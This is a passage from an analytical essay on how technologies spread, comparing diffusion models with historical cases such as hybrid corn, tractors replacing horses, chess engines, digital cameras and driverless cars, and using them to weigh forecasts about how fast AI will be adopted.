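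Young writes the general case as d*x*/d*t* = *λ*(*G*(*x*) − *x*), where *x* is the share of people who have adopted, *G*(*x*) is the share whose requirement is met when adoption is at *x*, and *λ* is how quickly people act. Adoption stalls at the first point where *G*(*x*) equals *x*. In one of Young's examples, adoption levels off at half the population. In another, where requirements are lower and closer together, it grows faster than exponentially until it reaches 10%.

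Critical mass comes closest of these models to a true tipping point, because a tiny improvement can decide whether a product stays small or reaches everyone. It applies only partly to AI, since a chatbot can be as useful to its first user as to its hundred-millionth. Critical mass is more plausible for AI agents that have to deal with one another, or in offices where people hide their use of AI until enough colleagues admit to theirs.

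### The same curve from different causes

Suppose that 10% of potential users have adopted a technology. The table shows what share will have adopted a year later under the threshold model, with the two spreads used above, and under the Bass model with average parameters.

| Quality during the year | Threshold model, spread 0.5 | Threshold model, spread 2 | Bass model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops improving | 10% | 10% | 17% |
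| Doubles | 54% | 17% | 17% |
| Quadruples | 93% | 28% | 17% |

The wide threshold model and the Bass model give the same answer when quality doubles, but they differ when the pace of improvement changes. In the threshold model, adoption stops as soon as quality stops improving, and a burst of improvement brings in a burst of users. In the Bass model, quality matters only at the start, when it makes the product worth talking about. After that, it has no effect on how fast news of the product spreads. A more realistic version of the Bass model would let a better product raise *p* and *q*, but even then a breakthrough would take years to reach most people.

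A pause in quality improvements would be the cleanest way to distinguish the threshold model from word of mouth, but AI systems have kept improving since ChatGPT came out. The shape of the adoption curve is little help because both models produce nearly the same one. The threshold model produces a cumulative bell curve if quality grows steadily, while word of mouth with no outside influence produces a logistic curve. With suitable scaling, the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point, which is less than the error in most surveys.

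Young looks for finer differences between the models by dividing the growth of adoption by *F*(1 − *F*). Under contagion, this ratio stays constant if everyone is alike and word of mouth is the only influence, and otherwise falls throughout. Under the threshold model with log-normal requirements, it falls until half of users have adopted and then rises, by about 22% between 50% and 90% adoption. The difference therefore appears only after half of users have adopted, when most of the spread worth forecasting has already happened.

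Young also shows that contagion cannot speed up adoption after the halfway point. Adoption can still speed up then if people wait for evidence of how well the product has worked for others, which Young calls social learning. An office worker who starts using AI after watching a colleague finish early with it fits this description better than one who starts after only hearing of ChatGPT.

Real adoption probably mixes these causes. In Stokey's own model, users differ in size, and each must pay a fixed cost to learn a new method. That cost falls as more neighbours adopt, so a quality improvement leads a few users to adopt right away, which lowers the cost for the next group.

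### Hybrid corn

Supporters of both explanations can point to hybrid corn. Seed producers crossed specially bred lines of corn to get plants that yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary varieties. Farmers had to buy the seed but needed no new machinery, so this is about as simple as a change of technology can be. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* (Ryan and Gross, 1950) reports that the experimental stage ended in about 1927 and that use in Iowa was practically universal a little over ten years later.

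Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, had his assistant Neal Gross interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction about hybrid seed corn, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. They first published the results in 1943. Farmers had mostly heard of the seed from salesmen, but their neighbours persuaded them to try it. This closely matches the Bass model, with salesmen as the outside influence (*p*) and neighbours as the source of imitation (*q*).

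The farmers also ran their own tests. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) shows from Ryan's data that almost none of them planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time, and that only those who started very late planted a larger share at first. The share of farmers who had tried the seed was therefore much larger than the share of land planted with it, so counting only those farmers would have overestimated how far the change had gone.

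Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, had earlier fitted logistic curves to hybrid corn's share of the corn acreage in 132 districts across 31 states. The curves fitted closely, with an R² above 0.90 everywhere. They started at different times, rose at different speeds and stopped at different heights, and Griliches found that profit largely explained all three differences. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so they added more bushels where land was already productive, and those districts switched fastest. A district with a speed of 1.00 on Griliches's scale went from 12% to 88% in four years, while a district at 0.5 took eight.

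Profit explains the speed of adoption under either model. In the threshold model, a larger gain is enough to persuade more farmers to adopt. Griliches adds that a larger gain also speeds up learning, because people notice a big difference sooner than a small one. However, Griliches could not fully separate the effect of money from that of social position, because poor farmers tended to have poor corn land.

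The ceilings on adoption are easier to interpret. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt planted almost only hybrids, while the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota had leveled off at 30 to 60%. Yields there were so low and erratic that the seed paid only on the better or irrigated land. Those farmers had had two decades to learn from others, so a lack of information cannot explain why adoption stopped there. Hybrid corn had passed the threshold for the typical American farm but not for their poorer, unirrigated land.

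Breeders also had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, because a plant suited to Iowa's growing season did badly elsewhere. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s but the South only in the mid-1940s. Hybrids made up 10% of the corn planted in parts of Iowa by 1936, but in parts of Alabama only after 1948. Even if every district had needed just four more years after reaching 10%, the country as a whole would have needed about sixteen.

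General-purpose AI may spread in the same uneven way, because lawyers, nurses and accountants may each have to wait for a version that suits their work. Adoption could then be abrupt within each occupation but smooth across the economy, so a national adoption curve would not show the sudden changes.

### Machines in mines, mills and railways

Most business technologies cost more to try than a bag of seed. In a 1961 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield tracked how twelve innovations spread among the larger firms in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. All but one required heavy new equipment. According to Stokey, the time until half of the firms had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable or required a smaller investment.

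Mansfield's equation matched the observed speeds almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997. But it used six fitted numbers, one for each industry and two for profit and cost, to explain only twelve speeds, and the estimates were somewhat sensitive to a single innovation, the tin can. The apparent precision is therefore not credible, though the direction of the two effects is, and it agrees with the corn data.

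A technology that spreads along a regular S-curve can be rare for decades and then take over quickly, without crossing any special threshold. American railways first used a diesel locomotive in 1925. Diesels made up only about 10% of locomotives in 1945, but almost 90% by 1955. A logistic curve that climbs from 10% to 90% in ten years is at less than one locomotive in 50,000 twenty years before it reaches 10%, so a slow start followed by a rapid rise is not evidence of a threshold around 1945. To show that something special happened then, a historian would need separate evidence, such as a change in fuel costs or in the engines themselves.

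### When countries start and how much they use

Comparisons between countries can separate how late a technology arrives from how heavily people use it afterwards, which a single adoption curve mixes together. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer ones sooner. In an earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), where the average was 47 years, the delay shortened throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before computers.

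Researchers rarely had a record of when a technology arrived in a country, so they inferred the date from the bend in that country's usage curve. Use grows quickly at first and then settles into a slower trend, so if the curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived recently.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. It also estimated depth of use, meaning how much of a technology a country uses relative to the size of its economy. The table gives some of the estimates, with depth of use in the average country as a share of the Western level.

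| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, years | Depth of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The delay before countries adopt a new technology shrank everywhere, and fastest outside the West, so poorer countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones. But the gap in how much they use them widened, and Comin and Mestieri estimate that this widening accounts for most of the growth in income differences during the twentieth century. The trend is loose. A technology's year of invention explains only about 11% of the variation in how much it is used outside the West, and the gap in use is smaller for computers and the internet than for cars.

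Part of the fall in lags comes from the limits of the data. The internet is dated to 1983, so a dataset that ends a few decades later cannot show a 50-year lag for it, while late adoption of spindles could show up over two centuries. Countries that have not yet adopted a recent technology are left out of its average, which makes it seem to spread faster. This problem affects the long decline from spindles to telephones and cars much less than the single-digit lags of the most recent technologies. Comin and Mestieri also use only the estimates that are precise and plausible, about 65% of the total.

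In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo updated this work with 31 technologies, including wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They found an average lag of 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. They also report that the gap in depth of use has begun to close, with developing countries using 4G at 135% of the rich-country level. But their mobile data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone, so the 4G figure is poor evidence of heavy use, though it is good evidence of fast arrival.

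Depth of use also changes the shape of the curve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, find that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. A household gets its first telephone only once, but the number of calls it makes can keep rising for decades. The number of AI users can likewise level off while the work they hand over keeps growing, or rise sharply while most people ask only an occasional question. Claims about adoption should specify whether they refer to the number of users or how much they use AI, because the threshold for trying a system is much lower than the threshold for relying on it.

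### ChatGPT and the household record

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares ChatGPT with consumer technologies in American homes, from electricity to the microwave oven. Among technologies that reached 70% of households, the trend in the time they took to do so falls from about 40 years for one introduced in 1900 to 17 years for one introduced in 2000. Extended to 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the trends predict about 8 years to reach 10% of the population and 10.5 years to reach 30%. By Epoch AI's estimate, 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly in just under two years, and 30% did about six months later. ChatGPT therefore reached 10% about four times as fast as the trend predicted and went from 10% to 30% in about a fifth of the predicted time.

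The comparison favors ChatGPT in some ways. Electricity required wiring a house, and a microwave oven cost money, while ChatGPT was a free web page for people who already had a computer or a phone. Epoch AI also compares individuals with whole households, though it considers the two similar enough for the purpose. But weekly use is a stricter test than owning an appliance, which may go unused. A margin of four or five to one is too large for these differences in measurement alone to explain. ChatGPT's low price probably accounts for much of it, and that is a real feature of the technology, since people need little reason to try something free.

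The historical trend toward faster adoption is weaker than it looks. The sample includes only technologies that had reached 70% of households by 2005, when the data end. A technology introduced in 1980 therefore had 25 years to qualify, while one introduced in 1900 had more than a century. This excludes slow recent technologies and makes the recent ones look faster as a group. The time to reach 10% mostly avoids this bias, and Epoch AI finds no shortening in that measure when it includes every technology in the source. ChatGPT's fast early adoption thus looks more like a break with the past than the continuation of a long acceleration.

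Growth in ChatGPT use later slowed. Weekly use had risen from 10% to 30% in six months, an increase of 1.35 in log-odds. A logistic curve that kept this pace would have reached 62% after another six months. In a poll for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), only about 35% of registered voters had used ChatGPT in the previous week. The earlier figures come from web traffic and the later one from a poll, so the exact slowdown is uncertain, but the gap between 62% and 35% is probably far too large for the difference in method to explain. In the same research, the share of Americans who said they used any AI tool at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% in the early summer of 2025 to 38.9% in November.

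The reported level of AI use depends heavily on the question. When the poll asked about specific AI services, 54% of women and 60% of men said they had used at least one in the past week. Among people over 65 the figure was 34%, which Epoch AI compares with internet use in that age group around 2007 and smartphone ownership around 2015 or 2016. The poll took place three years after ChatGPT's release, while smartphones took eight or nine years after the first iPhone to reach a similar share of older Americans, so AI has spread much faster even in a group that usually adopts late.

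*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* shows that estimates of the Bass model's parameters are biased and shift systematically as more years of data come in. In particular, the estimated influence of existing users on new adopters tends to fall, so curves fitted to a young technology tend to overstate that influence. This is a good reason to distrust any S-curve fitted to the first two or three years of AI use, including those based on business surveys.

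### Where the clock starts

Every estimate of how fast a technology spreads depends on the starting date, which people have some freedom to choose. The programmer Beck, who uses hybrid corn as an analogy for AI at work, counts 80 years from Mendel's paper on heredity to near-complete use in the Corn Belt, or 20 years from the first seed company. Griliches counts from when a district reached 10% adoption, which shortens the fastest cases to about four years.

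Electric cars show how much the measured lag depends on the chosen invention date. Fink and colleagues date the invention to a General Motors prototype of 1973 and find an average lag of 37 years. Electric cars were on the road well before 1900, and counting from then would more than double the lag. Counting from about 2010, when mass-market models went on sale, would nearly eliminate it. Most of those 37 years were spent making batteries good and cheap enough, and little of the delay came from buyers' hesitation. A lag measured from invention includes both the time a technology takes to become usable and the time it then takes to spread. Only the second period is relevant after a technology becomes usable, so the averages of 42 or 45 years are too long to use as forecasts for a technology that already works.

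A chart that begins at launch has its own drawback, because it leaves out earlier years that contain information about later sales. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that household products typically spent a long time between development and launch, and that those with a longer wait also took longer to reach peak sales after launch.

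Epoch AI considers the objection that ChatGPT's spread should be measured from GPT-3, the 2020 model from which its technology grew. By that measure, ChatGPT took just under four years to reach 10% of Americans instead of two, which is still half the time the trend predicts. Measuring from the first language models would lengthen this to several decades. Epoch AI rejects that starting point because those early models were far less useful, and the example of the electric car supports this reasoning. But the fast figure then covers only the period after ChatGPT had become good enough for casual questions. It can't be used to estimate how long AI will take to become good enough for work that people cannot easily check.

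### The technologies that are missing

Failed technologies rarely leave enough data to fit an adoption curve, so studies of adoption mostly cover successes. Griliches studied a seed that came to dominate the Corn Belt, and all twelve of Mansfield's innovations eventually reached every large firm. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 major technologies from a database of 104 because those had good data from both rich and poor countries, and they treat the 25 as typical of everything invented in two centuries. Epoch AI notes that not everyone owns products such as waffle irons, and its 70% rule excludes them.

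This selection has little effect on Griliches's finding that profitable districts switched faster, because that finding compares how quickly districts took up hybrids once good ones were available to them. But it badly weakens the argument that use of AI must take off because use of earlier technologies did. Any technology that goes from no users to nearly everyone must pass through a period of steep growth, so a sample of successful technologies will always show one. It would be more useful to know what share of all technologies that became good enough for their first enthusiastic users then took off, counting those that stalled, as the waffle iron did and as hybrid corn did in western Kansas, but that share can't be calculated from any of these studies.

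## What horses, chess, cameras, speech recognition and driverless cars show

Successful technologies always show a steep rise somewhere, so an example of a sudden take-off is useful only if its dates and numbers are accurate. *Horses*, the text of a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025 by Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, offers three examples. Jones says that engines got about 20% better each decade for two centuries, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He concludes that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly.

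For this example and the others people cite with it, we can ask whether the underlying progress was steady, how long the new technology took to go from worse than the old way to better, and whether progress sped up afterwards. The first two questions bear on the claim that steady progress produces a sudden rise in use, and the third on the claim that use makes later progress faster.

### Four decades of falling horse numbers

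The census counts in USDA's *Horses and Mules* show a much slower fall than Jones describes. The table lists these counts alongside estimates of tractor power from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001).

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Change since the row above | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −6.3 million | 40% |
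| 1940 | 13.9 million | −5.0 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −6.3 million | 88% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −4.7 million | 97% (1960) |

The number of horses and mules in the census fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, not 90%. A fall of 88% took from 1920 to 1959. The number of horses alone didn't fall by 90% between 1930 and 1950 either. That would have left at most 1.9 million horses, but about 2.1 million farms still had at least one in 1950.

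Farms lost roughly five or six million animals in each decade from the 1920s to the 1950s, so the decline is close to a straight line on an ordinary chart. The annual percentage decline rose from about 3% in the 1920s and 1930s to 6% in the 1940s and more than 9% in the 1950s, because similar losses were a larger share of a shrinking herd.

Horse breeders did change course quickly, and they did so earlier. Olmstead and Rhode found that the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) in six important breeding states peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of its level a decade before. By then, horses made up only 15 to 30% of new investment in farm horsepower, except in the worst years of the Depression. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture noted that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to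 keep numbers steady.

The herd shrank slowly because horses live a long time and many farmers kept theirs after buying a tractor. The animals' average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. In 1956, two-thirds of the farms still working horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days, according to a government survey described in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

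Jones is therefore partly right. Farmers changed what they chose for new power within about a decade, even though the number of horses took four decades to fall. But this shift came when tractors supplied only about a tenth of farm power, so anyone tracking the number of horses would have noticed it many years late.

### Why tractors took decades

Economists have long asked why farmers didn't switch from horses to tractors sooner, since tractors cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s. Olmstead and Rhode answer that early tractors could do only part of a horse's work. The heavy gasoline tractors of the 1900s could plow and harrow, but they could not cultivate growing crops or power the equipment they towed. The Farmall of 1924 was the first tractor that could work between rows of crops. One maker introduced rubber tires in 1932, which made tractors useful for hauling. Within six years,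 95% of new American tractors had them.

Each improvement moved another job from horses to tractors. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode therefore object to the usual form of the threshold model, in which a farm should buy a tractor only if it is above a certain size. Farmers chose among many combinations of tractors and horses, so they faced many break-even points.

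Tractors also had to compete with cheaper horses. In real terms, a mature horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915, and feed became cheaper too, partly because tractors freed land once used to grow it. Farmers in the South, where few tractors were yet suited to cotton, could buy horses that northern farms and cities no longer needed. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in trade and shipped them to the South. A new technology's success in one place can thus raise the threshold for adopting it elsewhere.

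Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* argues instead that tractors spread slowly because for many farms they weren't yet worth buying. In their model, farmers always choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses and labour, can rent anything they need, and face no delays in learning or borrowing. When they fed in actual prices, wages and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960, the model reproduced the slow S-curve of tractor numbers.

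Two changes account for most of the spread of tractors in the model. The average tractor's quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, which is at least 22% a decade and close to Jones's figure for engines. Farm wages, which added more to the cost of horse teams than of tractors, stagnated until about 1930, fell by half in the next four years, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. The model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and far fewer than the actual number if quality is held at its 1910 level instead.

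The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity to match output in every year. The real test is how well the model predicts the numbers of tractors and horses in the years between. It does well on tractors but predicts a much steeper fall in horses after 1940 than actually occurred. Farmers kept old horses they barely used, which would explain at least some of that gap.

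The two papers also disagree about how much the price of horses affected tractor adoption. Manuelli and Seshadri find that holding the price at its 1910 level makes hardly any difference, because buying a horse was a small part of the cost of using one. This does not fully answer Olmstead and Rhode, whose argument also relies on cheaper feed, the main expense of keeping a horse. Both papers agree that a 1950 tractor was a different machine from a 1920 one, and that much of the apparent delay in adoption was the time it took to make those improvements.

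Tractors improved fastest, relative to their price, before most farmers had one, and progress did not speed up after they had replaced horses. Quality-adjusted tractor prices fell steeply until the mid-1920s and changed little afterwards. Olmstead and Rhode describe developments after the Second World War as mostly larger sizes, refinements to existing designs and comforts for the driver.

### Fifteen years to overtake a grandmaster

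Jones's second example is chess, where he says computers improved by 50 points a year on the Elo scale. In 2000 a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later would lose 90% of them. The Elo formula makes it possible to test whether those figures fit together. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the first player's expected score per game is

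*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a score of 90% requires a lead of about 382. To go from 90% to 10%, the grandmaster must fall from 382 points ahead to 382 behind, a swing of 763 points. At 50 points a year, that takes just over 15 years. After ten years the grandmaster would still score about 34%. Jones's dates would require 76 points a year.

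His starting date is also doubtful. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) treats that match as the point when chess computers became superhuman. Deep Blue was a specially built machine, so a grandmaster may still have done well against an ordinary home computer in 2000, but not against the best computer available.

Jones's claim that chess programs improved steadily is better supported. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to learn about AI, examined the top program's rating on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years, partly because the testers switched to faster computers.

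How long chess programs took to surpass humans depends on the skill level you start counting from. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years from beginner to superhuman play. Someone who cared only about beating grandmasters would have seen nearly all the useful change in the last 15 years or so of that period.

A gain of 50 Elo points a year raises a chess program's log-odds of winning against a fixed opponent by 0.29 a year. Going from a 10% to a 90% success rate requires a gain of 4.39, which would take about 15 years at that pace. At recent rates of progress, AI would take about four to five years to make the same gain on METR's software tasks and 11 to 12.5 years on the tasks in the survey of workers. Winning games and completing tasks are different things, but by this measure AI is improving faster than chess programs did, and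 much faster on software.

Chess ratings do not show programs improving faster after they passed human players. *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why progress might even slow down. No program can play better than perfectly, and the post cites research that puts perfect play at a rating of around 3,600. The best programs were already at about 3,400 to 3,500. The post also points out that rescaling the ratings would turn their straight-line growth into exponential growth without changing any prediction about who wins.

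### Jones's own job

The third example is from Anthropic, where Jones and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new hires in 2024. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month.

This change was much faster than it was with horses or chess. But if the staff as a whole lost 80% of their 4,000 questions to Claude, those account for only about 3,200 of the 30,000 it answered. Most of the rest were probably questions nobody would have asked a busy colleague. Jones estimates that Claude costs a thousand times less than he does, which suggests that use grew so much largely because asking became almost free.

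Jones gives no measure of how good Claude's answers were before and after December, so the example cannot show that a steady improvement caused the sudden change. Anthropic's staff also had easy access to the model and strong reasons to try it. The episode shows that such a change can happen within a few months for one task in one willing office, but it provides little evidence of how close together different offices' thresholds are.

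### Cameras sold faster, but did not improve faster

Digital cameras fit the adoption claim better than horses do. The Camera & Imaging Products Association, a Japanese trade body, counted about 5 million shipped in 1999, 15 million in 2001, 43 million in 2003 and 60 million in 2004. Annual growth rose from about 43% in 2001 to 66% in 2002 and 77% in 2003, then fell to 38% in 2004.

Resolution did not accelerate in the same way. Apple's QuickTake 100 of 1994 took pictures of about 0.3 megapixels, Nikon's Coolpix 950 of 1999 took 2, and Sony's F828 of late 2003 took 8. Resolution doubled about every 22 months up to 1999 and about every 28 months after that. The trend is rough because it rests on three models in different price ranges, but it gives no evidence that mass sales made sensors improve faster.

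Buyers also needed more than resolution. During the same years, prices fell, memory cards held more, and more homes had a computer to store pictures on. The speed-up in sales fits Mollick's account, but any or all of these other changes could also have caused it.

Digital camera shipments fell from a peak of about 121 million in 2010 to about 35 million in 2015, as people turned to the cameras in their phones. Early phone cameras took worse pictures than the cameras they replaced, but people accepted the lower quality because they already had their phones with them.

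### Speech recognition was useful before it was accurate

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, predicted in the mid-2010s that people would go from barely using speech recognition to using it all the time when its accuracy rose from 95% to 99%. The way errors compound supports his prediction. If errors on each word are independent, a 20-word message comes out perfect 36% of the time at 95% accuracy and 82% of the time at 99%.

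Progress in speech recognition slowed as systems became more accurate. Google reported that its systems got 23% of words wrong in 2013, 8% in 2015 and 4.9% in 2017. The error rate fell by nearly two-thirds in the first two years and by about two-fifths in the next two, though Google may not have used the same test each time. By 2020 the best research systems got about 98% of words right on clear recordings of people reading aloud, but noisy rooms and overlapping voices remained harder.

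Many people started using speech recognition before it was 99% accurate. Amazon released its Echo speaker in late 2014, and by 2020 about a quarter of American adults owned a smart speaker. They mostly asked for music, the weather and timers. If the speaker plays the wrong song, its owner can ask again, so 95% accuracy is enough. A wrong word in a contract or a medical note can do far more harm, and many people who were happy to talk to a speaker kept typing at work.

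Ng was right that the difference between 95% and 99% accuracy matters more than it seems to, but the forecast wrongly treated speech recognition as one use with one threshold. Some uses became worthwhile well below 95%, and others needed more than an accurate transcript, because the system also had to understand what the speaker wanted.

### Driverless cars went unused for a decade

Driverless cars come closest to having a single high threshold. A car that needs a person watching the road all the time saves no labour, however rarely that person has to act. Google began its driverless-car project in 2009, but the project, which became Waymo, did not offer the general public rides without safety drivers until October 2020, near Phoenix.

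Waymo's cars became much more reliable during the wait. Its reports to California's vehicle regulator show that safety drivers had to take over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015, 5,100 in 2016, 11,000 in 2018 and 30,000 in 2020. The distance doubled about every 13 months over that period, with the largest proportional gain in the first year. It dropped to about 8,000 miles in 2021, probably because Waymo did more of its testing in San Francisco's crowded streets. Because the measure depends on where the cars drive, it is a poor guide to exactly when they became good enough.

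Use then grew quickly. Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, 50,000 in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, a fivefold rise in each of two successive years. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000. That is still fast growth, but rides were doubling about every fifteen months, up from about every five.

By the spring of 2025, the number of cars limited Waymo's growth more than the software did. It had about 1,500 cars, each giving around 24 rides a day, so it could not have met a sudden rise in demand without building and licensing more. An AI model that runs in a data centre can be offered to new users much faster, although it needs computing power to serve them. The long period when driverless cars went unused is the more useful lesson, and it applies wherever somebody must watch the system for as long as the job takes.

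### How often progress itself jumps

None of these examples shows capability leaping ahead of its earlier trend. Such leaps do occur. AI Impacts looked for them in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year, and five years later someone reached 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

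AI Impacts applied this method to 38 trends and found 63 events that produced a discontinuity of at least ten years. In most of these, the earlier trend was too unclear, or the jump too small, to be remarkable. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke from a well-established trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
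- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. That share is far too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. AI Impacts calls its result a loose upper bound. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* examined a list of 50 technologies and found 12 that seemed to have a big discontinuity. It guessed that a third of those would be confirmed on closer inspection, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The post suggests that even this may be too high.

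The size of a jump also depends on the trend line chosen. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing along a hyperbola, which fits the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison. A huge jump on one measure also need not make a technology useful to many people. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and was a commercial failure. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

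Some trends did speed up and stay faster for a time, which is what the feedback claim requires.

| Trend | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubled every 104 years | doubled every 43 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Air speed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |

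These accelerations began around a particular invention or discovery, such as the printing press or the jet-propelled car. Superconductors come closest to a feedback loop. A surprising discovery in 1986 set off a rapid search through similar materials, and the record temperature for superconductivity rose from about 30 kelvin to about 125 by 1988. But the extra effort came from researchers who saw a promising new direction, and it did not depend on the materials being widely used.

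### Does a weaker version come first?

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a general reason to expect gradual change. If many people are trying to build something valuable, someone will probably build a slightly worse version before anyone builds the good one. That version will be worth using, so it will spread and begin to change the economy. Christiano turned this into a testable forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

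The history of tractors supports his argument. Early models could do little more than plow and drive stationary machinery, but farmers bought them for those jobs and often plowed their neighbours' fields for a fee. Studies from 1915 to 1922 found that 40% or more of tractors did some paid work of this kind. Smart speakers are another example, since they could handle music requests years before most people would trust them with a letter.

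The argument is incomplete, however, because a slightly worse version may fall below the threshold and go unused. Grace's account of the first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how this can turn steady progress into a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 mph, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes lacked that range until 1919, and by then they were much faster. The first to cross non-stop flew at around four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump that AI Impacts puts at 351 years of progress.

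The jump was in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been visibly improving for 16 years before it. Grace makes a similar point about ballistic missiles. A missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so the first one to cross was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Anyone who had followed the speed of shorter-range rockets could have predicted this.

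Whether people use a weaker version of a technology depends largely on how much trouble its failures cause. A tractor that could not cultivate still saved farmers time on plowing, because they could use horses for the rest. A car that drove well for 1,000 miles and then needed rescuing could not carry passengers without someone supervising it. Christiano's argument therefore works best for AI tasks that people can split up or check easily. Where they can do neither, AI may improve for years with little effect on how much people use it.

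## Why use can lag long after a tool works

An AI system can be good enough for a task and still not be worth buying, because a business often has to make other changes before it benefits. These changes, which economists call complementary investment, include reorganisation, training, new software and new rules. The firm has to recover this one-off investment before it breaks even. For example, the user who misses half of the system's errors saves 12 minutes a task when the system is 90% reliable. If this user's firm must first spend 500 hours moving records and retraining staff, it has to complete 2,500 tasks to recover that time, or about 1,050 if the system is 95% reliable. Even at 95% reliability, a firm with 500 such tasks a year would take about two years to break even.

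### Electric motors in factories built for steam

In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the delayed benefits of computers with those of electric power. Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and factories probably began running machinery with motors a year later. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats David's figures for the turn of the century, when only 3% of American homes had electric light and motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives figures for the following decades.

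| Year | Motors' share of power capacity for driving machines | Growth in output per hour over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

The motors' share rose at a fairly steady pace in the last three decades of the table, by 20, 28 and 25 percentage points. But the gains in output per hour from electricity accelerated sharply only in the 1920s.

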